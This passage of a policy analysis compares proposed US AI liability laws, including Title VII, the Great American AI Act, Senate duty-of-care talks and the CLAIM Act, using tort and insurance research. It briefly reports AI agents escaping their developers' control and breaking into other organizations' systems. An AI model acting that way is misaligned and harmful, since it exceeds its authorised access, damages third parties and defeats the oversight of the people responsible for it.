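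An AI lab that rents its model to a small medical startup is in somewhat the same position as DuPont. The lab may earn only a few thousand dollars a year from the startup, but if the startup goes bankrupt, injured patients will try to show that the lab is a developer too. The lab's cheapest response might be to stop serving medical startups. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers of implant materials from most such lawsuits, but Title VII has no rule for component suppliers.

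The comparison has limits. DuPont could give up the implant business with little loss, while renting out models is a large part of what AI labs do. A lab's model also contributes much more to a bad answer than Teflon did to a badly designed implant, so the case for holding the lab responsible is stronger.

Other research suggests that liability can encourage innovation. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2017) found that patents on medical devices fell by about 14 percent in states that limited what patients could recover from doctors and hospitals. The likely explanation is that doctors who fear lawsuits will pay for devices that make treatment safer, so limiting their liability shrinks the market for those devices.

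W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993) that American manufacturers with low or moderate liability costs did more product research as those costs rose, while manufacturers with very high costs did less. At the average level of liability costs, liability increased research spending relative to sales by about 15 percent.

None of these studies covered software, and patents are a poor measure of progress in AI, where companies keep many advances secret. Still, it makes sense that liability encourages safer inventions when a company can afford the damages and drives companies away when potential damages far exceed the profit. Thierer's worry is therefore more convincing for a startup or a supplier with a small stake in a risky field than for OpenAI or Google.

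### Whether lawsuits prevent injuries

In *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022), Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black studied hospitals in five states that capped malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005. After the caps, preventable complications in these hospitals generally increased relative to those in states that had not changed their rules. This suggests that the threat of paying damages makes institutions more careful.

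But liability can also make users less careful. A 1994 federal law stopped most lawsuits against manufacturers over small planes more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) that a plane became less likely to crash once it passed that age. Owners and pilots apparently took more care when they could no longer sue the manufacturer.

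That finding matters for AI systems whose users can check the work, such as an AI agent that a company lets edit its customer database, but much less for a 14-year-old in crisis. Title VII applies the same rules to both, although a court would probably reduce the damages awarded to a careless adult.

Lawsuits may have prompted two chatbot companies to add protections for minors, though both were also facing bad publicity and an FTC inquiry. OpenAI announced parental controls about a week after the Raines sued in August 2025, and Character.AI ended open-ended chats for users under 18 that November, while several families were suing it. Critics could note that the companies acted under existing law, without Title VII, but the failures in Common Sense Media's tests of ChatGPT for Teens suggest that the existing pressure has not been enough.

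### Small developers and their insurers

Neither liability title exempts small companies, so whether a startup survives a lawsuit would often depend on its insurance. Insurers are becoming more cautious about covering AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked state regulators to let them exclude claims involving AI from policies. AIG said it had no plans at that time to use its exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

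CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* identifies missing data as a basic problem, because insurers need to know how often AI losses occur and how large they are. Suppose a startup has $1 million in annual revenue and a 1-in-200 chance each year of owing $5 million. An insurer that knew this could charge about $25,000 plus expenses, but one that could not rule out a 1-in-20 chance might charge $250,000, a quarter of the startup's revenue, or refuse to sell the policy.

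Even good data would not solve the problem of losses that happen together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 clinics, and each has a 1 percent chance a year of owing a patient $1 million because of an AI error. The insurer pays an average of $10 million a year. If the errors are independent, it will almost never have more than 20 claims in a year. But if all the clinics rent the same model, and a bad update causes such an error at every clinic once a century, the insurer still pays an average of $10 million a year but owes $1 billion in the year of the bad update.

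AI may still be insurable despite these exclusions. In 2014 standard business policies began to exclude many data breaches, and a separate market for cyber insurance grew to cover them. Specialist AI policies have been sold through Lloyd's of London since 2025. Weil and Arnold also argue that insurance probably won't make AI companies pay for the harm they cause unless the law makes them liable for it. On this view, a liability law would help create the insurance market that small developers need.

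That may be true eventually, but the market could take years to develop, while Title VII would take effect 180 days after enactment. CSIS recommends that the federal government start with a database of AI incidents, modeled on aviation's safety reporting system, which it considers the cheapest of its four proposals. Congress could also delay Title VII for small companies or cap what they owe. A complete exemption would be harder to justify, because a small company's companion app can hurt as many children as a large company's.

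### Lawsuits and rare disasters

For ordinary injuries, lawsuits have an advantage over regulation because companies know more about their own products than regulators do. Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that safety regulation becomes more attractive when a company could not pay for the harm or might never face a lawsuit. Both problems arise with the worst AI disasters. A lab can go bankrupt before paying for a catastrophe, and if terrorists used a model to design a pathogen, investigators might never learn which one.

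Future of Life Institute, by contrast, argues that the size of such harms is a reason to make the developer pay. The findings in its model bill state that victims, deployers and other downstream companies could not absorb or insure them. Similarly, the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, would make AI developers and some deployers strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, because victims cannot recover much from a small group of attackers with little money. But developers may not be able to pay for such harm either.

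The nuclear industry's insurance system is one model for raising more money. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of each American nuclear site carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The law caps their liability at that amount, and Congress would decide what to do about any further losses.

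CSIS suggests that Congress prepare a federal backstop, similar to the one for nuclear accidents, for AI losses that private insurers cannot absorb. But the nuclear fund spreads its cost across more than 90 reactors, and there are only a handful of leading AI labs. Five labs would each have to contribute more than $3 billion to match it. A cap on the labs' liability would also leave taxpayers or victims to cover losses above it, which would weaken the labs' incentive to avoid the worst accidents.

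Title VII does not require insurance or create a shared fund. It could still help compensate victims after a disaster if the developer had money left, but it would be a weak way to prevent one. Audits and testing before release are better suited to prevention, and most other federal proposals on catastrophic risk rely on them.

### Other federal proposals

The White House published its framework two days after Blackburn released her draft. In it, the White House advised Congress to avoid "ambiguous standards about permissible content" and "open-ended liability" in rules for protecting children, according to Reason. The chatbot duty doesn't define the harms it covers, so it looks very much like what the White House was warning against. The White House also opposed any new federal rulemaking body for AI and asked Congress to stop states from penalizing developers when other people use their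 systems unlawfully.

*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by October the administration was presenting lawsuits as the way to keep AI safe without new rules. The two positions are compatible if the White House wants courts to apply existing law. But experts doubt that existing law covers agents that escape their developers' control. If the experts are right, the administration is relying on lawsuits that victims may not be able to win.

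#### Audits in the House

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which focuses on catastrophic risks from the most powerful models. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a safety plan, follow it and hire a licensed auditor, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. They would have 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody was in imminent danger. Violating the rules on plans and reports could cost them up to $1 million a day.

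The Great American AI Act would not give injured people a new right to sue, but it would preserve their common-law claims. For three years, it would displace state laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models. Auditors would be immune from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited, so a careless auditor could lose its license but would not have to compensate victims. This removes one reason to be thorough.

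*Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, presents the proposal as a way to turn leading state rules into national standards. Industry, civil society and labor groups opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* reported that the co-chairs of a House commission on AI, including the Democrat Ted Lieu, said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

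#### A different duty of care in the Senate

The "duty of care" that Senate negotiators are considering is quite different from Blackburn's chatbot duty. It would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, according to Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. States could not enforce their own laws on some of these risks, such as the use of AI to design biological weapons.

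*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and could send government auditors to test its products. These powers would let the government act before anyone was hurt. They would do little for a family whose teenager came to harm, because a chatbot's failure to suggest a hotline is not the kind of catastrophic risk they cover.

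Ted Cruz canceled a committee vote before the August recess, according to Stan, and by late September the talks had stalled. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

#### New rights to sue over AI agents

After AI agents broke into other organizations' systems, several members of Congress took up the issue of liability again. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

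A week later, Trahan released the draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). If the Act let companies such as Hugging Face sue, it would fill one of the largest gaps in Title VII.

On the same day as Trahan, Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, announced a framework on catastrophic risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). She wants mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*).

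| Proposal | Who would owe a duty | Harm it addresses | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot duty (Title I) | Chatbot developers of any size | Undefined harm to users | The FTC and state attorneys general |
| Title VII | Developers of any AI system, and some deployers | Physical, financial, reputational and emotional harm to anyone | Injured people, and federal and state attorneys general |
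| White House framework | No new general duty on developers | Whatever existing law covers | Existing agencies and courts |
| Great American AI Act | Mainly developers of the most powerful models with revenue above $500 million | Catastrophic risks | Federal and state attorneys general, with licensed auditors |
| Senate talks | Developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic risks | The federal government, with appeals to the courts |
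| Hawley-Murphy bill | Developers and operators of AI agents | Hacking | Courts, in criminal and civil cases |
| CLAIM Act | AI developers | Harm to third parties | Injured third parties |

#### After the November elections

None of these proposals appears to have advanced since the November elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the result to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but thinks it could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight. Trahan will be in the House majority in January, which should help the CLAIM Act. Lieu will also be in the majority, which may hurt the Great American AI Act. Durbin is retiring from the Senate, so Hawley would need a new Democratic partner to reintroduce the AI LEAD Act.

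President Trump could also veto any bill. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the threat of a veto to favor light rules, which Londono supports. Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new AI rules, because existing powers were adequate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so Democrats would need many Republican votes.

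A bill that relies only on lawsuits might have a better chance than one that creates a regulator, since the administration says it wants lawsuits to keep AI safe. The White House would still find Title VII hard to accept, because it makes developers liable for foreseeable misuse and covers nearly every kind of harm. A narrow bill about agents that break into computer systems would be easier to reconcile with the framework, particularly if it applied only when the developer was running the agent.
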